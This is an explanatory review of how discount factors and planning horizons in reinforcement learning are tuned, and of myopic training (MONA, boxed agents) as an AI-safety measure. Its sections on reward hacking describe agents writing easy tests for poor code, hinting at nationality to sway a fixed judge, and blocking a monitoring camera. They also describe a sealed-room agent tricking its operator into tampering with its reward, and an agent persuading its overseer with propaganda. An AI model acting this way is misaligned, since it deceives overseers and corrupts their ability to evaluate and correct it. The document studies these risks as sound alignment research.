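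Theorem 2 assumes the agent knows the rewards exactly. Theorem 3 drops that assumption and replaces the count of policies with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random noise. Jiang and colleagues did not prove that this measure rises with γ, but it rose in 10,000 random problems.

### The best horizon in simulations

Jiang and colleagues then generated 1,000 random problems of the same size. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states, and average rewards ranged from 0 to 1. For each problem, they produced 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories). Each trajectory had ten random actions. They ran the planner with eleven discount factors from 0 to 0.99 and kept γ_eval at 0.99.

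The average best γ rose with the amount of data but stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65. These values correspond to effective horizons of less than three steps, in a task with a horizon of 100. This increase with data also appeared within almost all of the individual problems. Even the largest datasets had only about 25 samples per state-action pair. At that size, the bound in Theorem 2 is lowest at γ = 0, so real planners could use longer horizons than the bound suggests.

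Random problems like these probably exaggerate how short the best horizon is. When every action can send the agent to any of half the states, its position a few steps later depends little on what it does now, so it loses little by not looking ahead. In chess and software development, by contrast, an early mistake can matter for the rest of the task.

A shortage of computation can have the same effect as a shortage of data. In another test, the agent had an accurate model of the RockSample benchmark problem but could not search it fully. It used UCT, an algorithm that samples possible futures from the current state. Episodes lasted hundreds of steps, but the best scores came from a much smaller search depth. The best depth increased as the number of sampled futures rose from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 100,000.

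The experiment closest to ordinary tuning used cross-validation. The researchers divided the data into three parts, planned with two of them and used the third to estimate each policy's score at γ_eval. They repeated this with each part held out in turn and kept the γ with the best average score. The best fixed γ varied with the amount of data, and cross-validation came close to it for each amount. A simple outer loop can therefore roughly find the horizon the data supports, even if the developer doesn't know the theory.

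Tuning can also choose too short a horizon. A model built from a small validation set contains less randomness than the real environment, and Jiang and colleagues warn that a myopic policy may look better in that model than it is in the real environment.

### A low discount factor as protection against overfitting

Many agents learn without building a model for planning. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) studied temporal-difference learning in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*. In this method, an agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the future reward from each state s. After each step, it moves this estimate toward the reward it just received plus γ times its estimate for the next state.

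They proved that lowering γ is equivalent to adding a regularizer, a penalty that discourages a learner from fitting its data too closely. An agent that learns with a low γ produces exactly the same sequence of estimates as one that keeps the evaluation discount γ_e and adds the penalty λV(s)², with

λ = (γ_e − γ) / 2γ

once the rewards and the learning rate are rescaled to match. If γ_e is 0.99, lowering γ to 0.9 gives a λ of 0.05, and lowering it to 0.5 gives 0.49. The penalty pulls all value estimates toward zero, so a few lucky samples can't make a state look extremely valuable.

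The penalty applies only when the agent updates a state, so states that rarely appear in the data get little of it and states that never appear get none, even though their estimates need it most. In tests on small grid worlds, lowering γ helped considerably when data was scarce, but less when the data covered the states unevenly. It also helped less when the agent's location quickly stopped depending on where it started, because even a short record is then fairly representative and there is less overfitting to prevent.

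Amit and colleagues also trained simulated robots with TD3, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, for at most 200,000 steps and scored them on undiscounted total reward. With the full 200,000 steps, discount factors around 0.99 worked best. With less experience, lower values generally did better, such as γ = 0.8 for a four-legged robot. The results varied so much between robots that Amit and colleagues recommend a separate search for the discount factor for each environment and amount of data.

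Other regularizers can substitute for a lower γ. In the grid worlds, L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, worked about as well as a lower γ. With the robots, the researchers fixed γ at 0.999 and varied the L2 penalty. This helped less than a lower γ in some cases and more in others, especially with little data. A developer who has another way to control overfitting therefore has less reason to shorten the horizon. The best γ depends on the training method as well as the data, and it can rise when a developer improves something that seems unrelated to horizons.

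### When looking further ahead adds nothing

In some tasks, a long horizon doesn't help even when the agent has perfect knowledge. For any problem with finitely many states and actions, there is a value of the discount factor γ above which raising it further no longer changes the best policy. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call this value the Blackwell discount factor. Above it, more foresight doesn't improve the policy, but errors in the planner's model can still make it worse.

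They divide the planning loss into bias, the loss from a shorter horizon when the model is exact, and variance, the further loss from using an estimated model. Their bound on the total loss depends partly on how much future reward differs between the best and worst states, and on how much the agent's choice of action affects its next state. If actions have no effect on the next state, an agent with γ = 0 loses nothing. This is true of a recommender system if today's suggestions don't affect tomorrow's users, but not of Krueger and colleagues' toy news recommender, whose articles changed its audience.

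Missing information can also shorten the useful horizon. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random problems with ten states and merged the states into eight, six, four, two or one group, so the agent could see only which group it was in. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as the number of groups fell. With one group, γ = 0 was enough, because an agent that can't tell states apart can't act differently in them, and so can't take advantage of reaching a good one.

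They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. With exact sensors, the longest horizon (0.98) worked best. With moderate noise, a shorter one could do better, and with heavy noise no discount factor worked. This was one simple task with ten agents per setting, so it is more an illustration than a general result.

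If the same holds for language-model agents, context length and training horizon should rise together, because an agent that remembers more of its situation can make better use of a longer horizon.

### When a billion steps of data are not enough

If a lack of data were the only limit, a large enough dataset would remove it. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed record of past behaviour. They used up to one billion recorded steps per task, about 1,000 times the usual amount. The simulated robotics tasks were moving eight cubes into place, solving puzzles with 20 or 24 buttons, and steering a humanoid robot through a giant maze. To isolate the difficulty of long sequences, they removed other obstacles such as interpreting camera images.

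More data often made little difference. On the 20-button puzzle, the standard method SAC+BC succeeded 17% of the time with one million steps of data and 16% with one billion. The researchers then tried nine kinds of changes, including networks up to 35 times larger, longer training and different learning rates. Some helped on particular tasks, but in general none helped as much as the methods they call horizon reduction.

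Park and colleagues blame errors that build up through bootstrapping. In one-step learning, the value estimate for each state relies on the estimate for the next state, so it picks up that estimate's error and adds some of its own.

They demonstrated this with a task like a combination lock. The agent had to choose the correct one of two actions in each of up to 4,096 states, and any mistake sent it back to the start. One learner updated its estimates one step at a time. The other added up 64 recorded rewards before relying on an estimate, which cut the longest chain of updates from 4,096 to 64. Both learners matched their immediate targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's estimates were much further from the true values. Its errors grew with distance from the goal, and its success rate fell faster as the lock became longer.

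On the robotics tasks, the researchers applied the same technique, called n-step returns, with 25 or 50 steps. They also built SHARSA, which combines n-step returns with two policies, one that picks a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and another that picks the actions to reach it. The table gives success rates with one billion steps of data, or 100 million for the maze.

| Task | SAC+BC, one-step | SAC+BC, n-step | SHARSA |
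|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| 20-button puzzle | 16% | 71% | 96% |
| 24-button puzzle | 16% | 36% | 71% |
| Humanoid maze | 36% | 91% | 53% |

Despite their name, the "horizon reduction" methods kept the training horizon long and made it usable. All of these methods used a discount factor of 0.999, so rewards 1,000 steps away still carried considerable weight. With 50-step returns, a reward that far away reaches an action through 20 links instead of 1,000, but its weight doesn't change. These results support the view that learning limits the horizon, but they also show that a better algorithm can raise the limit when a thousand times more data does not.

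None of the methods mastered all four tasks, and n-step returns assume that the recorded behaviour was nearly optimal over short stretches. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training on fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies impossible to tell apart, even with unlimited data. For example, if two routes give the same rewards for 50 steps and only one then leads to a prize, an agent that learns from 50-step segments alone has no reason to prefer that route. N-step returns include an estimate of what follows each segment, which would solve the problem in this example if the estimate were accurate.

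*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) raises a different problem. The recorded rewards come from the old behaviour, so they can misrepresent what the new policy would earn. The paper proposes a model that predicts the agent's state any number of steps ahead in a single jump, and it caps the length of the jump to keep learning stable.

Other researchers are trying to shorten the chain further. *Transitive RL* (2025) learns the value of a long journey by combining the values of two shorter ones. Repeatedly halving a 1,000-step journey reaches single steps after about ten rounds. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) combines a planner that sets subgoals with a controller that chooses several actions at a time. All of these researchers treat the difficulty of long horizons as an engineering problem, which is a reason to expect the limit to move.

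Language-model agents may avoid part of the problem. Many of their training methods credit each action with the reward the episode actually earned, so no chain of estimates builds up. This credit is noisy, because the result of a long episode depends on hundreds of actions, and it is hard to tell which ones mattered. More episodes reduce the noise, so data and computing power may matter more for these agents than they did for Park's robots.

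### Patient agents that seem impatient

Even an agent with no discount factor can act as if it had a short horizon. In *Myopia and Discounting* (2017), the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson describe agents that value a future reward as much as a present one but can only make a noisy forecast of it. Each agent combines its forecast with what it would expect from such events in general. The noisier the forecast, the more sensible it is to rely on the general expectation.

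Suppose that expectation is zero and that the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the time t until the event. The best estimate is then the forecast divided by 1 + αt, where α is the noise variance added per step divided by the variance of the true values. On average, the agent behaves as though a reward t steps away had a weight of

D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt)

With α = 0.01, a reward 100 steps away counts for half as much as an immediate one. If better forecasting halves α, the same reward counts for two thirds as much. The weight also falls more slowly at long delays than it does under ordinary discounting. A constant γ that gave a weight of one half at 100 steps would give about 0.001 at 1,000 steps, whereas α = 0.01 gives 0.09.

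Gabaix and Laibson's model describes people, and it applies to an AI agent only if the agent corrects for its own uncertainty in roughly this way. If it does, the agent can start acting on a longer horizon with no change to any setting. A developer who checked only the discount factor would see no change, even though the agent had begun to give up more now for rewards much later.

### Where the two views agree

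If errors in learning keep the best horizon short, that horizon should lengthen as agents get more data, better algorithms, more search and fuller information about their situation. A developer who runs the same sweep every year may therefore choose a longer horizon each time without deciding that agents should look further ahead. Researchers could check this prediction by examining discount factors that agents adjust during training and turn limits beyond which scores stop improving.

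People who expect ever longer horizons can accept all of this and treat today's short optimal horizon as a temporary result of weak learning. Jiang's simulations and Park's robots both fit that reading. Neither side can treat a short optimum as a lasting safeguard, because it holds only for the data and methods that produced it.

The two sides also have reason to agree that tuning can reward foresight only up to the evaluation horizon. In Jiang's theory, the best planning discount never exceeds the evaluation discount. In Krueger's experiments, agents gave up immediate reward only for gains that the outer loop later counted. An agent's goals could still extend beyond the evaluation horizon.

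They differ about what happens below that ceiling. If learning limits the horizon, the horizon should stay short wherever the future is hard to predict or the agent's actions barely affect it, however long the evaluation lasts. Trading in a noisy market may be such a case. Selection among trained agents depends less on prediction. Krueger's cooperators had a discount factor of 0 and forecast nothing, and the outer loop copied them because cooperation had already led to higher reward. An outer loop can therefore keep a far-sighted habit that happens to work, even if the agent forecasts too poorly to plan that far ahead.

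## The view that developers should hold the horizon short

The case for holding the horizon short rests on situations where a higher score does not mean a better agent. If the reward is slightly wrong, a longer horizon gives an agent more ways to exploit the mistake, and a successful exploit raises the score. Developers who sweep over horizons and choose the one with the highest score would then mistake the exploit for an improvement and keep the horizon that made it possible.

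Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step from multi-step reward hacking. In a single-step hack, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. In a multi-step hack, an undesired strategy earns a high reward only because at least two steps work together. For example, an agent that writes tests for a program and then the program itself can write very easy tests, then a poor program that passes them. The easy tests gain it nothing by themselves, and the poor program would fail better tests.

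Multi-step reward hacks are harder to catch than single-step ones because there are far more possible sequences of actions than single actions. Early steps can also spoil the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations no human has seen. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward after they notice bad behaviour, so this approach doesn't correct the hacks they miss.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took its 37th move in the second game for a blunder and later thought it brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins games is a good move. But when a reward only approximates what the developer wants, a baffling strategy that earns a high reward may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and the overseer (the person or system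 that supplies the rewards) may be unable to tell which.

### From approval-directed agents to an AI in a sealed room

The idea of replacing an agent's foresight with an overseer's goes back to 2014, when the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent takes the action it estimates a human overseer would rate highest after long consideration. In chess, it would play the move its overseer thinks best, even if a stronger move exists. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes to do less damage than in an agent that pursues a goal of its own. A careless overseer would make the agent careless, but an agent with a slightly wrong goal might work against the people trying to correct it.

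In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) instead let the agent plan, but only within an episode. Their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator who reads its messages and types in rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn zero reward. The agent can influence the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until all the rewards for the episode are final. Gaining power outside the room therefore can't increase the reward the agent is trying to maximize.

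Cohen and colleagues warn that this reasoning can fail even if the room is perfect, because the agent has to learn where its reward comes from. It might conclude that its reward is the number the operator types, or the number stored in the computer's memory. Both theories fit its experience equally well if nobody has tampered with the memory. An agent that believed the second theory might trick the operator into starting something, once outside the room, that would alter the stored number.

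Their remedy is to make the agent favour theories that need little memory to predict an episode. They assume that modelling the outside world along with the room takes more memory than modelling the room alone. Under that assumption, they prove that a strong enough penalty on memory would probably lead the agent to settle on a harmless theory. Nobody could run the algorithm, since it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

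This agent is short-sighted only about what happens after the episode. If a misleading argument would win a better rating before the episode ends, the agent has reason to build that argument over many steps. *IID vs Myopia*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes episodic myopia, in which the agent chooses each action to increase all the remaining rewards in the episode, from absolute myopia, in which it considers only the next reward. On step 10 of a 50-step episode, an episodically myopic agent would consider 41 rewards and an absolutely myopic agent would consider one.

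Cohen and colleagues need the sealed room because an agent could otherwise gain power outside it and use that power to raise its reward before the episode ended. Absolute myopia needs no such barrier, but training then gives the agent no foresight, so the overseer has to supply it.

Myopic training also doesn't guarantee myopic cognition. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes the two, defining myopic cognition as the agent itself giving no weight to later rewards. Its example is a button that gives an agent 1 point now and costs it 10 points in the next episode. A short-sighted agent should press it. But if the agent reasons that its earlier self faced the same choice and decided the same way, pressing means a total of −9 (1 point now, minus the 10 its earlier self cost it) and refraining means 0, so it refrains even though it cares only about the present episode.

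Uncertainty about the current step can have the same effect. Suppose the 10-point penalty instead applies to pressing at any step after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it has already passed that step expects pressing to lose more points than it gains. In both cases, refraining looks like patience, although the agent puts no value on the future.

### How MONA divides the work

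MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) combines absolute myopia with ratings from a far-sighted overseer. The table compares the objectives that different kinds of training give an agent at step t of an episode that ends at step T.

| Training | What the action at step t should maximize, on average |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t)r(T) |
| Myopic | r(t) |
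| MONA | r_I(t) + r_A(t) |

Here r_I is the instantaneous reward, which the environment gives for the action itself, and r_A is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects for the rest of the task. The agent receives both rewards immediately, so MONA can use a discount factor of 0.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the test-writing agent earns 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.7 for easy ones. Its program then passes half of the thorough tests, for another 0.5, or all of the easy ones, for another 1.0. With γ = 1, ordinary training compares the totals, 1.3 and 1.7, and teaches the agent to write easy tests. MONA compares only 0.8 and 0.7, and teaches it to write thorough ones. The overseer only has to avoid rating easy tests higher, and doesn't have to realize that they make cheating possible.

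Rating each step does not by itself make training myopic, because an ordinary algorithm adds up the ratings and the agent can still learn to accept a low rating now for higher ones later. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave the ordinary and MONA agents identical ratings and varied only whether later rewards counted toward earlier actions. Excluding later rewards was enough to prevent the multi-step hacks that ordinary training produced.

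Approval can come from a human, a hand-written rule, an AI judge, a prediction market or an entire research project. The main restriction is that it must not depend on what the action turns out to cause. In the online discussion of a post by Farquhar and colleagues, co-author Rohin Shah suggested relaxing this restriction slightly for agents that use a computer, by showing the overseer the screen that appears right after each action. Shah's example is an agent booking a restaurant table. If an inattentive overseer approves a click on "Menu", the next approved action should be to go back, and the one after that to click "Book". The agent may waste some steps but should still finish the task.

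A MONA agent can in principle be very capable. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if approval exactly matches the future reward an optimal agent would earn. If approval instead matches the future reward a human expert would earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert. At every step it picks the action that would lead to the most reward if the expert took over afterward, which can't be worse than the expert's own choice. Both results assume perfect optimization and measure success by the specified reward. They also assume an overseer who knows the long-run value of every action, which is the hardest assumption to meet.

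### What the agent has reason to control

The main safety result is about agents' incentives. Farquhar and colleagues draw a diagram with arrows from each action to the things it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is trying to maximize.

Under ordinary training, such a path runs from the action to the state it produces, then through later states to later rewards. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every state and reward until the end of the episode. Under MONA, the current action's objective excludes later rewards, so every relevant path stops at the current step. By Theorem 3.1, the agent has an incentive to control the state its action directly produces, the instantaneous reward and the approval reward, but nothing after them.

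The agent still has a reason to manipulate the approval, for instance by making a useless action look promising to a human rater, but it has no reason to prepare to manipulate later ratings.

The theorem describes what training rewards if the diagram is accurate. It doesn't establish what a trained network will do. The memory problem in the sealed room shows how an agent's beliefs can differ from an accurate diagram. The proof also assumes that approval has no connection to later states, so it fails if someone bases approval on observed results.

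### The horizon as an adjustable setting

Developers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode. In M-step myopia, the agent maximizes the actual rewards over the next M steps, and the overseer's approval accounts for later consequences. This method is close to MONA when M is small and is the same as ordinary training when M is as long as the episode.

M is a strict cutoff, like the end of an episode. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1,000 points 50 steps away still counts for about 5 points now, but with M = 10 it counts for nothing.

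Later rewards can still influence an action indirectly when M is greater than one. Suppose the agent chooses each action based on rewards over two steps, the current one and the next. Its choice on step 2 then depends partly on the reward on step 3, and that choice affects what it earns on step 2. Since the agent considers the step 2 reward when it acts on step 1, the step 3 reward influences that first action too, despite being outside its two-step window. Farquhar and colleagues expect this indirect influence to be less dangerous than direct optimization over the longer span, but find its effects hard to predict.

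A longer horizon also doesn't always bring more reward. They construct a small problem in which an agent looking one step ahead happens onto a path worth 91 points in total, while an agent looking two steps ahead chooses one worth −91. Similarly, an agent can stumble onto a long hack if preparing for it happens to pay off within M steps. Because of such cases, they could not prove that a given M rules out a given class of hacks. They argue that finding a hack by accident is much less dangerous than searching for one through training.

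The size of a step matters as much as the number of steps. A step might be one click, one message or one call to a website. If a developer lets the agent write a whole program as a single step, myopic training places no limit on planning within that step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that an overseer can judge it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. For a very capable agent, such a step could be very small.

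### How approval can turn back into ordinary training

The amount of protection depends on how the overseer chooses an approval rating. Farquhar and colleagues describe six methods, which the table lists from safest to least safe.

| Basis for approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how well they could finish the task themselves after this action | The agent can learn only plans the overseer could carry out |
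| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent can learn only plans the overseer can recognize as good |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, estimates the action's value | The predictor may see that a hack will pay and rate it highly |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
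| The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer uses the result | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer uses the reward it earned | The agent can learn any hack that ordinary training could teach |

They expect the second method, in which the overseer judges a plan without carrying it out, to be the right choice in many cases. People can often recognize a good plan they could not have produced.

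The last method recreates ordinary reinforcement learning, as the formulas make clear. If the overseer waits for the episode to end and sets

r_A(t) = γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t)r(T)

then adding the instantaneous reward gives exactly the ordinary objective in the earlier table. The training code would still use a discount factor of 0, but every later reward would count toward the action. A developer therefore can't tell from the discount factor alone whether training is myopic.

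Less extreme uses of outcomes can also bring back hacks. In one test, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, and a fixed copy of it then decided on the loans. When approval of the summaries depended on those decisions, the summarizing model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. Although it could no longer coordinate with its future self, it could still influence the fixed copy.

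*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to test approval learned from examples. Camera Dropbox is a small grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking the camera that watches it. Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did what Heath intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for an agent with perfect approval in the original data.

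The learned approval may have been safe only because the agent learned so little from it. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that fails at nearly everything rarely has a chance to cheat. The experiment therefore does not show whether learned approval can be both safe and useful.

### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo argued against this general approach in *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020), before MONA appeared. His central point is that an overseer who rewards an action for its long-run value has to predict its consequences, so long-range consequences still shape the training. If the overseer's estimates are good, an agent can earn high approval by planning ahead, just as it would earn high reward in ordinary training, so myopic training could produce a long-range planner.

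The mathematics supports part of this. In ordinary training, the long-run value of the best behaviour satisfies

Q(s, a) = R + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. Now take any approval function M(s, a) and put it in place of Q. Rearranging gives a reward function,

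R = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

for which ordinary training favours exactly the same actions as myopic training on M. For every myopic scheme there is a matching far-sighted one, so a discount factor of 0 can't make the best behaviour safe by itself.

Despite this equivalence, the two kinds of training can respond differently to mistakes. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an overseer overrates the best action in one state by 10 points. In the matching reward function, that action earns 10 points more, but every move into the state earns 9 points less. Discounted by one step, the extra 10 points are also worth 9, so the two changes cancel and the error gives the agent no reason to seek out the state. If a programmer instead sets an ordinary reward 10 points too high in one state, nothing cancels the error, and training can draw the agent there from many steps away.

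That defence works best when an overseer's mistakes are isolated. They may not be isolated in a case Ngo describes, where an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To rate the opening paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. The predicted propaganda might persuade the overseer, who would then approve of every paragraph that leads up to it.

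*Open Problems with Myopia*, which adapts this example, considers hiding the propaganda from the overseer. The overseer would then be harder to persuade but worse at judging where the novel is going. If the overseer rejects whatever is unclear, the agent can take only actions with immediate benefits that are easy to explain. Ngo makes the same point about building a rocket. An overseer who can't foresee the details of its design can't reward an agent for making the right bolts months before they are needed.

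A lot therefore depends on whether an overseer can predict enough to guide useful plans without being persuaded by harmful ones. Ngo doubts it, arguing that engineering usually depends on exact details more than persuasion does. The answer probably varies by task. A reviewer can judge a change to a program without imagining a propaganda campaign, but may only be able to judge a business strategy by imagining how people will react to it.

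Approval for long-run usefulness resembles Carlsmith's example of rewarding a model today for actions likely to raise later profit. Carlsmith argues that such training makes a model more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode.

Farquhar and colleagues accept much of this. They write that MONA offers no guarantees, because it removes only the training incentive for multi-step hacks. An agent might still reason about its own goals, which may differ from its reward, and choose an action that commits its future selves to pursuing them. Training wouldn't reward this directly, but it might favour agents that think this way because they do well in other respects. Every step toward a disastrous outcome might also look best to the overseer at the time.

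The MONA paper also concedes that its method does nothing to prevent single-step hacks. In the test-writing task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. The paper argues that single-step hacks are easier for overseers to catch than multi-step ones and can do less damage.

Later work suggests that this remaining problem is large. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) turned a set of classic safety tests into text-based tasks. Language models exploited the visible reward without any further training, and reinforcement learning widened the gap between that reward and the hidden safety score. The models settled on locally rewarding strategies before they found safer ones. Crediting individual actions more precisely didn't solve the problem. The experiments didn't test MONA, but they suggest that a shorter horizon would do little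 to prevent hacks that are rewarded immediately.

### Can a short horizon survive tuning?

A developer who adopts MONA has to choose the horizon M, the size of a step, and the basis for approval. All three are tunable. Farquhar and colleagues write that a longer horizon generally makes an agent more powerful and gives it more potential for multi-step hacks, and they treat a larger step as much the same as a longer horizon. They also expect approval that depends more on outcomes to bring higher observed reward and less safety.

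Tuning these settings for observed reward would tend to loosen them. This is an inference from their account of the trade-off, which they present as a choice for developers to make. Tuning may not always loosen the settings, because a longer horizon sometimes lowers the score, as in their example with −91 points, and errors in learning can make a short horizon score best for a while.

When the researchers added random errors to the approval reward in the Camera Dropbox game, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. An unreliable overseer could therefore add to the pressure on a developer to raise M, even though such an overseer is also less able to notice the hacks that a longer horizon allows.

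Loosening approval might not look like a change of horizon. Suppose an overseer keeps approving clicks that lead nowhere, and an engineer fixes this by showing the overseer the next screen, as Shah suggested. The engineer could use the same reasoning to justify showing the next ten screens, and eventually the finished task. Each change would make the ratings more accurate and probably raise the score, while M stayed at one.

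Tuning the horizon against a better score would help. On the test-writing task, MONA earned less observed reward than ordinary training but did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had trained on. A developer who tuned on those tests would have kept the short horizon. However, MONA is meant for tasks where nobody fully trusts the evaluation. Even when trusted tests exist, a developer who tunes against the same ones for long enough will start to select agents that exploit the tests' flaws.

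It is safer to fix M, the step size and the basis for approval before tuning begins, and let the outer loop adjust only the other settings. Fixing them wouldn't protect completely against far-sighted behaviour if the outer loop also copies weights according to long-run scores, since population-based training produced such behaviour in agents with a discount factor of 0.

Developers would also have to accept lower scores than competitors who left these settings free. In early 2025, in the discussion of the post by Farquhar and colleagues, one reader asked why companies hadn't adopted MONA if it worked. Shah declined to speculate about companies, but replied that it often lowers observed reward and that there was little serious reward hacking at the time, so developers probably shouldn't use it yet. By April 2026, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) was describing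 language-model agents that game their evaluators over many steps, and listed MONA as a possible remedy.

Farquhar and colleagues hope a coalition will form around systems that are good enough to give people what they want without pushing performance to its limit. They call this "a hope and a gamble".

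## Which discount factors tuning chooses in practice

If tuning favours long horizons, developers who tune the discount factor γ against a long evaluation should see γ rise until the horizon it implies matches the evaluation horizon. If tuning instead settles on a horizon that learning can support, γ should stop lower and rise as the agent becomes more competent. In most published results, γ stops short of the evaluation horizon, and in some it rises with skill. But at least one popular tuning method has its own bias toward short horizons, which makes a low γ harder to interpret.

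### A sweep over 57 games

Xu and colleagues compared four discount factors on 57 Atari video games, a standard set of tests for reinforcement learning. They trained IMPALA, an existing agent, separately on each game. The table gives its median score across the games, where 0% is the score of random play and 100% is that of a human player. Games began either from a position in a human's game or after a random number of idle moves.

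| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon, in steps | Median score, human starts | Median score, idle starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 144.4% | 191.8% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 211.9% | 257.1% |
| 0.998 | 500 | 208.5% | 210.7% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 114.9% | 153.0% |

A game's score counts late points as much as early ones, so the evaluation horizon was the whole game. But the best effective horizon was only 200 steps (a discount factor of 0.995), and extending it to 1,000 steps cut both scores by at least 40%. With human starts, discount factors of 0.995 and 0.998 gave nearly equal scores, so chance may have decided which scored higher.

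This sweep selected a longer horizon than IMPALA's developers had used with their discount factor of 0.99, but it did not select either of the two longest horizons tested. The increase alone therefore doesn't show that tuning favours long horizons.

The winning values of γ in the curriculum and nerve-fibre studies' sweeps were also below the maximum. They were too far apart for any single γ to serve as a general estimate of how far ahead tuned agents look.

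### How a meta-gradient adjusts γ

A sweep picks one γ for the whole of training, whereas the meta-gradient method of Xu and colleagues adjusts it after every update. Once an update has changed the agent's weights from θ to θ′, the method scores the new weights on a second stretch of play under the fixed reference discount factor, γ′. The chain rule then gives the direction in which to move γ:

change in γ ∝ (dθ′/dγ) × (∂J′/∂θ′)

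where J′ is the score under γ′. The first factor is the effect of γ on the new weights, and the second is the effect of the new weights on the score.

In a simple case, an action earns reward R and leads to a state that the agent values at V. Training treats the action as worth R + γV, so a slightly higher γ would have strengthened the action in proportion to V. The method raises γ if strengthening the action also makes the agent more likely to do what worked on the second stretch of play, and lowers γ if it makes the agent less likely to do so. This lengthens the horizon when the agent's estimates of the future have just proved useful.

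Before the automatic method started, Xu and colleagues had used their sweep to compare whole-game scores and had chosen γ′ = 0.995 themselves. They also tested γ′ = 0.99, IMPALA's original setting. In a footnote, they suggest that γ′ could be set for a longer horizon than the original problem's, perhaps one spanning many episodes. An outer loop with such a horizon would reward investments whose benefits come after an episode ends, as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

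The method can also miss the long-term effects of γ on training. In the Atari experiments, it measured only how γ affected the very next update. If a higher γ would have hurt at first but helped after thousands of updates, the method could not have detected the later benefit.

| How γ was set | Median score, human starts | Median score, idle starts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.99 | 144.4% | 191.8% |
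| Learned, with γ′ = 0.99 | 233.2% | 280.9% |
| Fixed at 0.995 | 211.9% | 257.1% |
| Learned, with γ′ = 0.995 | 267.9% | 275.5% |

A learned γ beat a fixed one in every comparison. Even with γ′ = 0.99, it beat the best fixed value from the sweep. The method could give each game its own γ and change it during training, and we can't tell from the median scores how much each of these advantages contributed.

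Part of the gain also depended on giving the agent's network the current γ as an input. An agent learns its value estimates for a particular γ, so they become inaccurate when γ changes. Without γ as an input, agents that learned γ scored only 183% with human starts and γ′ = 0.995, worse than agents with a fixed γ.

Xu and colleagues plot the learned γ for individual games but don't give an average or describe a general trend. Their scores show that adjusting γ helps, but not whether γ tends to rise toward γ′.

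In a smaller demonstration with a clearer result, tuning shortened the horizon where looking further ahead mainly added noise. The task was to predict the total reward along a chain of ten steps, with no actions to choose. Odd-numbered steps always gave 0.1 points, while even-numbered steps gave a random amount that averaged zero but was typically several times larger. The method could set a separate γ for each state. It learned a high γ in the odd-numbered states and a low γ in the even-numbered ones, even though the evaluation counted all later rewards in full (γ′ = 1).

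### A tuning method that favours short horizons

Meta-gradient methods can also choose a short horizon in error. Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022), in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, traced one such error to the critic, the part of an agent that estimates future reward. These methods score an updated agent using actual rewards from a short stretch of play and the critic's estimate of all later rewards. The whole score should use γ′, but the critic's estimates use the current γ, which is usually lower.

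Suppose an agent can take 1 point now or wait 100 steps for 10 points. With a reference discount factor of γ′ = 1, waiting is worth 10 points. But if the current γ is 0.95 and the method uses only one actual reward before relying on the critic's estimate, waiting is worth about 0.06 points. The score then has a horizon of about 20 steps, even though γ′ = 1 implies an unlimited one.

This bias reinforces itself. When γ is low, the critic's value estimates give distant rewards little weight, so the method favors policies that ignore those rewards and keeps γ low or reduces it further.

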